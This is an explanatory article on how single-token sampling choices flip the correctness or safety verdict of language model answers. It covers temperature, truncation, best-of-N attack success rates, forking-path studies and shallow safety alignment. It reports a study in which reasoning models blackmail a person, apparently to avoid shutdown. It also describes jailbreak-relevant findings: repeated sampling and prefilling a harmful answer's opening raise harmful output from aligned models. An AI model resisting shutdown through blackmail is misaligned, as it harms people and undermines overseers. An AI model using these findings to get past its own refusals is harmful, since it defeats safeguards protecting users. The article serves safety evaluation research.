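# When Single-Token Choices Flip the Meaning or Safety of a Model's Answer

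## How a language model samples an answer and what counts as a flip

A large language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token may be a whole word or part of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of them. A sampling procedure picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. Because each token is picked at random, sending the same prompt twice will usually produce two different answers. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes one answer refuses a dangerous request and the other fulfils it, or one states a fact correctly and the other gets it wrong. A flip is a change in the verdict on an answer, such as whether it is safe or correct, rather than only in its wording.

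### One token at a time

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that comes before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) pictures each draw as a dart thrown at a line of length 1, divided into one segment per token in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line. The throws are independent of one another, but the model redivides the line after each throw, based on all the tokens so far.

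An early token can therefore change everything after it. *Leak@k* (2025) gives a small example from research on "unlearning", which tries to remove particular facts from a trained model. After the model sampled "1", the first token of an answer it should no longer have been able to give, the probabilities of the answer's remaining tokens rose markedly. The choice of token affects the rest of the answer far more at some positions than at others, and the tokens at these more influential positions are called forking tokens.

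### What temperature and truncation do to an unlikely token

Most systems adjust the model's raw probabilities before sampling, which can greatly affect rare tokens. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and the first token of its reply to a harmful request is "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with probability 80%, "Sorry" with 19% and "Sure" with 1%.

Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Truncation removes some tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p truncation, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold.

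| Setting | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 94.6% | 5.3% | 0.015% |
| T = 1 (unadjusted) | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| T = 2 | 62.5% | 30.5% | 7.0% |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 80.8% | 19.2% | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p at 0.95 | 80.8% | 19.2% | 0 |
| T = 2, top-p at 0.95 | 62.5% | 30.5% | 7.0% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of "Sure" from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6,800, and raising it to 2 increases the chance to 7 in 100. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. At any temperature above 0, every token can still be sampled.

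The last row of the table shows that raising the temperature can bring back a token that truncation would otherwise remove. Systems conventionally apply temperature before truncation. At T = 2, "I" and "Sorry" together hold only 93% of the probability, so a top-p threshold of 0.95 also keeps "Sure", which it removed at T = 1, and "Sure" now has a 7% chance of being sampled. Rescaling can also raise the probability of an unwanted token that survives truncation, a problem that Holtzman and colleagues point out for top-k. If "Sure" started at 15% and "Sorry" at 5%, top-k with k = 2 would remove "Sorry" and raise "Sure" to 15.8%.

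Samplers truncate because language models spread a little probability over a very large number of poor tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that this tail holds 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing from it at least once is then 1 − 0.97^500, or nearly 100%. Holtzman and colleagues blamed this "unreliable tail" for the incoherent text they got when sampling from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without truncation.

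Actual settings vary by product. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a default temperature of 0.8. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used that temperature with a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9 for two of their three models. Some commercial models don't let users change the temperature, so an evaluator cannot request a greedy answer from them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

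### Why the greedy answer may not be the usual one

Where greedy decoding is available, researchers often use the greedy answer to represent a model's typical behaviour because it barely changes from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found some variation even at temperature 0 and attributes it to rounding on graphics processors and inconsistent labelling. A weakness of this approach is that it covers only one of the enormous number of answers the model could give.

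Sampling rarely follows the greedy path. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at each of seven steps, a random draw follows that path with probability 0.45^7, which is about 0.0037, or once in about 270 attempts. (The example is from Aboulalaâ, who gives the result as 0.0023, which is the value for 0.42.) The greedy path is also not always the most probable complete answer, since a slightly less likely first token can lead to much likelier continuations.

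The probability that a model gives a particular verdict is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it, however they are worded. Even the single most probable answer therefore does not establish which verdict the model usually gives. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses the capital of France as an example. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, it answers correctly with probability 0.9, although no single wording has a probability above 0.5.

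In that case the greedy answer matches the most common outcome, but the two can differ. Suppose the same three tokens have probabilities of 40% for "Sure", 35% for "I" and 25% for "Sorry". If "Sure" always leads to compliance and the other two always lead to refusal, greedy decoding complies every time. Sampling at temperature 1 refuses 60% of the time, because the probabilities of "I" and "Sorry" add up. Refusal is therefore the modal behaviour, meaning the outcome that occurs most often over many samples.

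*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) compared greedy decoding with a majority vote, in which the model samples many chains of reasoning and the most frequent final answer is chosen. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains, so the two methods must have given different answers on at least 17.9% of the problems. In safety research, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that greedy evaluations wrongly indicated that unlearning and alignment had succeeded, while an evaluation of the whole output distribution did not.

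### Improbable tokens, improbable answers, improbable verdicts

A model can be very unlikely to write a particular response and still be very likely to do what that response does, though the two probabilities are easy to confuse.

Nearly every long answer is improbable. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, even with the model behaving normally. Kuhn and colleagues note that the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially with its length. So the tiny probability of one particular harmful text is almost no evidence of how often the model produces harmful text of some kind.

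An improbable token often leaves the substance of an answer unchanged. For example, a refusal that opens with an unusual word is normally still a refusal. Aboulalaâ's claim that a single implausible token derails everything after it therefore seems too strong when applied to an answer's verdict.

Truncation does not reliably prevent improbable verdicts, however, because a verdict can be improbable even when no token leading to it is. Suppose a harmful answer appears only if ten successive choices all go one way, each with a probability of 50%. The answer then appears about once in 1,000 samples (1 in 1,024), but no ordinary top-k or top-p setting would remove any of the tokens that lead to it.

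*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used three measures of how readily Anthropic's models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. These were the probability of a keyword given the words before it in a fixed harmful sentence, the probability of that whole sentence, and the share of freely sampled answers that contained the keyword anywhere. The first two take little compute, since the model can score either in a single pass. But the keyword probability assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer, and the sentence probability may be a poor guide to how likely the model is to give the same information in other words. Sampling whole answers comes closest to measuring how readily the model gives the instructions, but it takes the most compute.

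### When a difference between answers is a flip

For factual answers, Kuhn and colleagues treat two wordings as having the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. They use a small language model to check this. On 300 answers that they labelled by hand, the model was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

The two answers in a flip can differ by a single letter. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. They call errors "confabulations" when they are arbitrary in this way and depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. A model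 that repeats a popular misconception in every sample is just as wrong, but this is not a flip because its answer stays the same.

Some cases are borderline. For a question about the launch date of a television service, the test that Farquhar and colleagues used treated "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" as having different meanings. Whether that difference should count as a flip depends on what the person asking needed to know.

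In safety evaluations, a judge, who may be a person but is more often another model, labels each answer. Larsen had judges choose between three labels: refuse (the answer declines, or redirects to safety), partial (it gives limited information with caveats) and comply (it answers directly). Any change of label for the same prompt counted as a flip. One request for copyrighted material produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones in 20 samples, though the samples covered four temperatures, so some of the variation may come from the settings. Partial answers are the most common outcome here, at 55%, but if they are merged with refusals, non-compliance becomes the most common, at 65%. The number of labels therefore affects both what counts as a flip and what counts as typical.

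A refusal declines the request, a harmful answer supplies what was requested, and some answers do neither. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and examined 50 final responses from the model Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model only translated the request back into English. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would count all 31 as successful attacks.

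Even judges that grade the content need a cut-off. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar scale but set the cut-off just above 0.5. Judges also make plain mistakes, which add apparent flips between answers that did not really differ.

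### From one sample to many

The harm probability, p, is the chance that the judge labels one sampled answer to a given prompt as harmful. This p is unrelated to the threshold in top-p sampling. Jones and colleagues call the equivalent quantity for any behaviour its elicitation probability. The value of p may change with the prompt, the temperature or the judge, even if the model stays the same.

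Suppose that someone sends one prompt N times, and each answer starts afresh with new random draws. One answer is not harmful with probability 1 − p. All N are not harmful with probability (1 − p)^N, because the draws are independent. So the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Drawing more samples from the same model raises the chance of at least one flip. If each independent sample has probability p = 0.001 of being a flip, that chance is 0.1% for one sample, 9.5% for 100, about 63% for 1,000, and 99.995% for 10,000. It passes 50% at 693 samples.

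When one answer in a thousand is harmful, 1,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, but about 37% of such batches contain none and some contain two or three. The expected number, Np, is therefore 1, while the probability of seeing at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Angell and colleagues blur this distinction in a footnote about a model that gets a million queries a day at p = 0.000001. That model averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is also about 63%. Multiplying N by p gives an accurate estimate of that chance only when the result is well below 1.

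The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that attempts are independent. These assumptions fit repeated sampling from an unchanged prompt well, but Nguyen and colleagues caution that they don't hold when an attacker studies each refusal and rewrites the request. If each of N prompts has its own harm probability, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Jones and colleagues use this expression for the risk across a whole deployment.

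Benchmarks contain many harmful requests, and the usual summary is the attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Under the same assumptions, it equals the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the requests. Putting the average p into the formula can give a different result. If ten requests all have p = 0.001, ASR@1000 is 63%. If nine have p = 0 and the tenth has p = 0.01, the average p is still 0.001 and ASR@1 is still 0.1%, but ASR@1000 is only 10%, because 1,000 attempts almost always succeed on the tenth request and never on the others.

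Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability p = 0.001 and otherwise refuses. An evaluator could truthfully report the most common behaviour (the model refuses), the average risk (one answer in 1,000 is harmful) or the worst of N samples (out of 1,000, at least one will probably be harmful). *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) computes the worst case by taking the highest harm score among the sampled answers and checking whether it exceeds a threshold. That maximum can't fall as N grows, so a worst-case figure can't be interpreted without N.

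## Factual answers and reasoning that turn on one token

When a language model works out who the British head of state is, it may write "The current year is" and then sample a year. It will probably answer Queen Elizabeth if it samples 2021 and King Charles if it samples 2024. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce forking tokens. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N treats each answer as a single draw with a fixed chance of going wrong, whereas the paper looks for the position within an answer at which it becomes right or wrong.

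### Forking Paths Analysis, step by step

Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts from one complete answer, the base path, which the model writes by greedy decoding. The analysis then works through the base path one position at a time:

1. At position t, take the model's ten most probable tokens and keep those with a probability of at least 5%.
2. For each token w that remains, copy the base path up to position t, put w there, and have the model write 30 continuations to the end.
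3. Have a second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, extract the final answer from each continuation.
4. Count the final answers to get an outcome distribution.

The outcome distribution o_t,w gives the probabilities of the final answers once token w stands at position t. Averaging over the tokens, each weighted by its own probability, gives the distribution just before the model samples at that position:

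o_t = sum over w of P(w | base path before t) × o_t,w

Suppose "2024" has a probability of 70% and leads to the answer King Charles in 95% of continuations, while "2021" has a probability of 30% and leads to that answer in 10%. Then o_t assigns King Charles a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 70%. One token later, that probability is either 95% or 10%.

Taken literally, the paper's formula also weights each continuation by its probability. Sampling already produces more likely continuations more often, so the formula counts their probability twice, and the 30 continuations provide less information than they would if weighted equally.

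The procedure is expensive. One base path took about a million tokens, or roughly $2 at GPT-3.5's prices, and the whole study cost about $500.

### Change points and survival

Plotting o_t at each position gives one curve per possible answer, and a fork appears as a sudden jump. To find jumps automatically, Bigelow and colleagues first reduced the curves to one number per position, the distance between o_t and the distribution at the start. A statistical model then divided this series into segments, fitted a straight line to each, and estimated the probability of a break at every position. The researchers counted an answer as having a change point if the estimated probability of one or more breaks was at least 90%. Because the software tended to find false breaks in nearly flat series, they tuned a noise setting by hand and added a little random noise to the data. The percentages below therefore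 depend partly on that tuning.

Change points only concern the path that the model actually took. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can cover the alternatives. Here the hazard h(t) is the total probability, at position t, of all tested tokens that would shift the outcome distribution by more than a threshold compared with the base path's own token. The main threshold was a Euclidean distance of 0.6, which requires at least 42 percentage points of probability to move from some final answers to others. Survival is the chance of getting through positions 1 to t without sampling any such token:

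S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The preprint gives a different formula, 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t), which looks like a misprint. A product of many small hazards is almost zero, so this formula would put survival near 100% for nearly every answer and make it rise with answer length. The paper's reported averages, between 0.13 and 0.33, fit the standard form.

A small chance of forking at each token adds up quickly over a long answer. If each token has a 0.5% chance of forking, the chance of at least one fork is about 39% over 100 tokens (1 − 0.995^100) and about 92% over 500.

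### What GPT-3.5's answers showed

In a 2025 ICLR conference paper, Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They used about 30 items from each of seven tasks, except HotpotQA, where they used about 18 at each of three difficulty levels.

| Task | What the model had to do | Answers with a change point | Mean survival to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
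| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, free answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several facts combined | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In many of the 63% of LastLetter answers with a change point, that point only marks where the answer appears, because the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote the final letters. AQuA and MMLU also had many change points close to the end. In HotpotQA, GSM8K and AQuA, most came in the middle, where an intermediate reasoning step could have caused them. CoinFlip was so easy for GPT-3.5 that the outcome of most items was practically certain from the first token.

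CoinFlip's survival figure of 0.20, read literally, conflicts with its nearly certain outcome. It would mean that about 80% of sampled answers hit a fork. Each fork moves at least 42 points of probability to other answers, so about a third of all samples should end differently. One possible explanation is that the calculation multiplies hazards along the greedy path, while most samples leave that path early by taking some harmless alternative. Sampling error in the outcome distributions may also contribute. Bigelow and colleagues found no correlation between an answer's survival and its number of change points. The hazards seem useful for comparing positions within an answer, but survival to the end is a poor estimate of how often a fresh sample would end differently.

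### A name, a digit and a bracket

The clearest fork came from a HotpotQA question that required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome for the first 33 tokens of the base path. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on June 19, 1967. The outcome distribution immediately collapsed to the wrong answer. With "Robin" at the same position, the distribution was completely different.

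The base path is the greedy answer, so "Mia" was the model's most probable token at that point. But when Bigelow and colleagues sampled 300 complete answers from the beginning, the most common answer was Robin Tunney. An evaluator who looked only at the greedy answer would have concluded that the model didn't know the fact, while one who took the most common sampled answer would have marked it correct.

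In a physics question from MMLU, the model had to calculate an acceleration. The base path wrote an equation that gives 8.9 metres per second squared, the correct option, but then stated the result as 9.8, the familiar value for gravity at the Earth's surface. The outcome was uncertain until the first digit of the result, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%.

A lower temperature would have made this error more common. At T = 1 the odds of "9" against "8" are about 1.9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares them, to about 3.5 to 1, and greedy decoding picks "9" every time. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, so when the wrong token is the most likely one, the model gives the wrong answer more often.

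Some forks occurred at tokens that carry no obvious meaning. In a GSM8K problem about electricity costs, the most probable answer was $3,528 if an opening bracket followed "weekly consumption" and $504 if the word "by" did. Both are wrong; the correct answer, $21, was the most probable at the start but disappeared partway through. The abstract of the conference version mentions a space in place of a colon as another surprising fork.

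### What the 5% cut-off leaves out

These forks occur at ordinary tokens, and the typical one is not an unlikely choice that derails a sound answer. Bigelow and colleagues checked whether change points tend to occur where the model wrote an improbable token, and found almost no correlation. The slight correlation was in the opposite direction, and many of the strongest change points fell on high-probability tokens.

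The study doesn't show what happens when a model samples a very unlikely token, however, because it tested none with a probability below 5%. Each such token is rare, but a long answer will almost certainly contain some, as in Aboulalaâ's example. The hazard is calculated as if all of them were harmless, so the survival figures leave out any forks they cause. This method would miss a token that appears once in 1,000 samples and leads to a harmful answer.

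Lowering the cut-off would be costly, since every additional token needs its own set of continuations at every position.

### How much of the chaos was noise

When an outcome's true probability is 50%, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A curve drawn from such estimates will jump up and down even if the true probability stays the same. Bigelow and colleagues described GPT-3.5's uncertainty as considerably more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest, but some of that apparent chaos came from the small samples.

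*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with far more sampling. Silico, an AI agent, did the research under human direction. The study used 100 MMLU questions and 200 continuations per alternative, increased to 1,000 for two questions, again with the 5% cut-off. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and a reasoning model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

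The curves became smooth almost everywhere as the number of samples increased, but a few sharp jumps remained. The differences between repeated estimates shrank in proportion to the square root of the sample size, as expected if they came from sampling error alone. So these newer models also have real forks, but the forks are sparse, and between them the outcome distribution stays flat or drifts slowly.

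This regularity reduces the sampling needed to find forks. *Forking Fast* used a program that locates the jumps and pools the samples from neighbouring positions between them. When the model resampled at every fourth token, pooling made 30 samples about as informative as 100. At the largest forks, however, the raw counts did slightly better than pooling. Skipping positions also reduces computation, but at a spacing of 16 tokens the analysis effectively missed forks altogether. Both models had only 8 billion parameters, and their continuations were fairly short, limited to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model.

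### An uncertain token is not always a fork

Resampling is so expensive that researchers have looked for signs of a fork in the token probabilities themselves. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the possible tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Researchers collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as it worked on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning one token held about 99.9% of the probability. The top 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60/40 split between two tokens. Words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because" were common in this group, while the most predictable tokens mostly completed words or expressions already begun.

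Wang and colleagues use "forking tokens" for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, but they did not measure how the final answers changed. A token can therefore meet their definition without meeting the one used in Forking Paths Analysis, and vice versa. A choice between "but" and "however" can have high entropy without affecting the result. Conversely, if the main token has a probability of 95% and a single alternative has 5%, the entropy is only 0.2, well below Wang and colleagues' cut-off, but Forking Paths Analysis would still test that position and might find a fork.

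Good evidence still suggests that the uncertain positions matter as a group. Lowering the temperature only at these positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it at all the others. Wang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but applied the updates only at the most uncertain 20% of positions. Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME than it did when trained on every token, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same with either method. Training only on the other 80% of positions gave much worse results.

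At a fork where the wrong token wins, a bias towards common tokens may be part of the reason. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the unigram prior, meaning how often each token occurs in the training text regardless of context. They showed that a model's prediction splits approximately into two factors:

P(token | context) ∝ (overall frequency of the token)^λ × (support from the context)

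The exponent λ falls as the context becomes more informative. It tends to be lower in larger models, and lower in reasoning models than in the base models they come from.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K problem in which a child, Aku, shares cookies with friends at a party. After "There are 4 friends", Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote a comma and divided the cookies among the four, leaving out Aku. The token "invited", which led to an answer that counted Aku, had a probability of 16%. When Liu and colleagues multiplied λ by 0.65 throughout the answer, "invited" became the most probable token and the final answer changed from 18 to the correct 15. A small change can matter because, if a comma were 1,000 times as frequent as "invited" in the training text, lowering the exponent by 0.1 would double the odds of "invited" relative to the comma.

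Across 1,536 problems, the same adjustment removed 14.3% of the model's errors, which would raise its accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. This was the best of several settings tried on the same problems, so the gain on new problems could be smaller. All nine models improved at their best settings, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. The party example compares two greedy continuations, which is weaker evidence of a fork than a full outcome distribution. Still, it plausibly explains how a model can have the right continuation available and not choose it.

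### Resampling a chain of thought

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so most studies of them resample sentence by sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and ten competition mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, averaging 144 sentences, and generated 100 continuations starting at each sentence.

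One study measured a sentence's importance by comparing the model's final answers when the sentence was present with its final answers when it wrote something with a different meaning there and continued. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had the largest effects, while those that carried out calculations had smaller ones.

An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranked calculations as most important. Its results differ because a model that has to answer before doing a calculation often gets the answer wrong, but if it can continue, it usually does the calculation anyway. The decisive choice came earlier, in the plan that led to the calculation. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the model was unreliable, so their results show which sentences matter when the outcome is uncertain, but not how often that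 is the case.

Deleting a sentence may have little effect if the model writes the same thing again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole chain of thought, and counted the attempts. They tested this on a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision, with effects equivalent to moving a 50% chance by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Plans for the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

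A chain of thought may therefore contain a striking sentence that had little effect on the outcome. A reader could not tell this from one transcript, because both the blackmail and the sentence about survival appear in it.

### How an early error gets defended

A model's mistakes become part of the text it continues. Once "Mia Sara" appears in the answer to the HotpotQA question, the model is far more likely to continue in agreement with it than to start again. In its next reasoning step, GPT-3.5 generated the false claim that Mia Sara had appeared in a particular film. This second error supported the first, and the final answer followed from both.

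Asking the model how sure it is after it has answered doesn't expose the problem. Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its percentage confidence in the completed answer and also measured the probability of the final answer token. Both were close to 100% for Mia Sara, although confidence was only about 40% at the first token. By the end, the token probabilities mostly reflect how well the answer fits the preceding text, so a false answer can get a high probability if it follows from a false premise.

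Bigelow and colleagues compare this with a person who says that someone woke up in a "hole" when they meant "hotel". The speaker would normally correct the word, while a language model might continue with a story about a hole. They suggest that a model with a hidden chain of thought might behave differently, since it can work out an answer before giving one.

Reasoning models can correct themselves. Bogdan and colleagues describe a problem asking how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons, plausibly, that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Converting the number to decimal would reveal the error, since 419,430 lies between 2^18 and 2^19. A model that has just written "20 bits" can still recover if it samples a sentence that starts such a check.

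Whether the model backtracks is partly a matter of chance. "Wait" is among the high-entropy tokens that Wang and colleagues found, so backtracking is often one of several plausible continuations.

Macar and colleagues tested how sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns in the chain of thought affected a model's decision in the blackmail scenario. Inserting sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts often changed the plan in the text immediately afterwards (62% to 65% of the time). However, the average effect on the final decision was close to zero, because the model did not act on these sentences or soon overrode them. Sentences with the same kind of content that the model itself generated at that point, obtained by resampling, had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail completely for some targets.

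A model's own mistakes would then be the dangerous ones, because an error the model was likely to make fits the surrounding text and gives it no reason to correct course. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment was about decisions, not facts, but another experiment by Macar and colleagues also suggests it. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which the hint led the model to that answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue 100 times from each sentence.

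The more of the biased reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. It did not detect the problem and start again, even though the hint was gone. The error rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence, so an answer can go wrong without any single choice having a large effect. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had been given a hint, so the hint seems to have made corrections less likely as well as errors more likely.

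### Predicting the outcome before it appears

Some outcomes are settled before the model writes anything. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models prompts from six behavioural tests, including tests of refusal and sycophancy, and sampled ten answers per prompt. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both possible behaviours. Ten samples will miss many rarer flips, because a behaviour with a 5% probability fails to appear in about 60% of such batches.

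They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. After each sentence, the probe estimated how likely the behaviour was to appear in the final answer. It correctly identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. A probe trained only on final answers did much worse, especially early in the chain of thought, which suggests that predicting a behaviour is a different task from recognising it in finished text.

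The probe's probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points on the free-form tests and 20 to 30 on the multiple-choice ones. Part of this error comes from the target values, each estimated from only ten continuations. One of the paper's refusal examples is uncertain for the same reason. The model complied in seven of ten continuations when the first sentence began with "Okay" and in four of ten when it began with "Alright".

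*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found similar signals even earlier. In models including Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, activations before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would call an external tool. Altering those activations flipped some decisions and usually lengthened the chain of thought, in which the model either resisted the change or produced reasons for it. In such cases the text may rationalise a choice that was already likely, and resampling a sentence in the middle would have little effect.

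If probes could reliably flag forks, an evaluator could sample only at those tokens. Probes so far predict how an answer will turn out, which is useful, but they do not identify the token that would change it.

Other methods use the branches to improve the answer. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) has a model redo the rest of its reasoning from many intermediate points and takes the most common result, which raised accuracy by up to 13% on the 2024 AIME. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) starts from a greedy answer, uses the model's confidence to choose a few likely forking points, samples new continuations from each and takes a majority vote. The result of the vote can depend on where the branches start. In the HotpotQA example, continuations from any point after "Mia Sara" would nearly all repeat the wrong name, while those from before token 34 would mostly give Robin Tunney.

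## Why a refusal depends on its first few tokens

When a model receives a harmful request, the token choice that matters most is often at the start of its answer. An answer that opens with "I cannot" will probably remain a refusal, while one that starts to comply will probably continue to do so. The way developers train models to refuse may explain this. They first train a base model, which learns only to continue text and often complies with harmful requests. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, which produces an aligned model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that this further training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, and calls the result shallow safety alignment.

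### Measuring the change at each position

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the aligned model's distribution for the next token and Q is the base model's, the divergence at position t is

KL_t = sum over tokens w of P(w | prompt, answer before t) × log [P(w | prompt, answer before t) / Q(w | prompt, answer before t)]

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the aligned model gives "I" 95% and "Sure" 5%, while the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is then about 1.34, using natural logarithms. If the aligned model later gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 88% and 12%, the divergence is only about 0.002.

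Qi and colleagues compared aligned versions of two small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with their base models. For each of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, they had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer. They then gave each aligned model and its base model the same answers and computed the divergence between their predictions at every token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model predicts the rest much as the base model would. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer, the share of requests for which the aligned models produced harmful content rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

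*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in KL divergence between the aligned Llama-2-7B and a copy retrained to answer over 95% of malicious questions. But the divergence also fell with token position on ordinary questions, where there is nothing to refuse. Part of the decline probably occurs because two models tend to agree more as the text so far narrows down what can come next, so a falling KL curve by itself is weak evidence of shallow alignment.

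### Starting an unaligned model on a refusal

More direct evidence comes from base models. Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal, let the base model continue, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table gives the percentage GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Base model | No supplied opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
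| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions, with no supplied opening, gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time, so a five-word opening made the base models about as safe on this benchmark as the aligned ones. Base models have presumably learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining a request rarely then fulfils it. "I apologize" alone works less well, probably because an apology can introduce many things besides a refusal.

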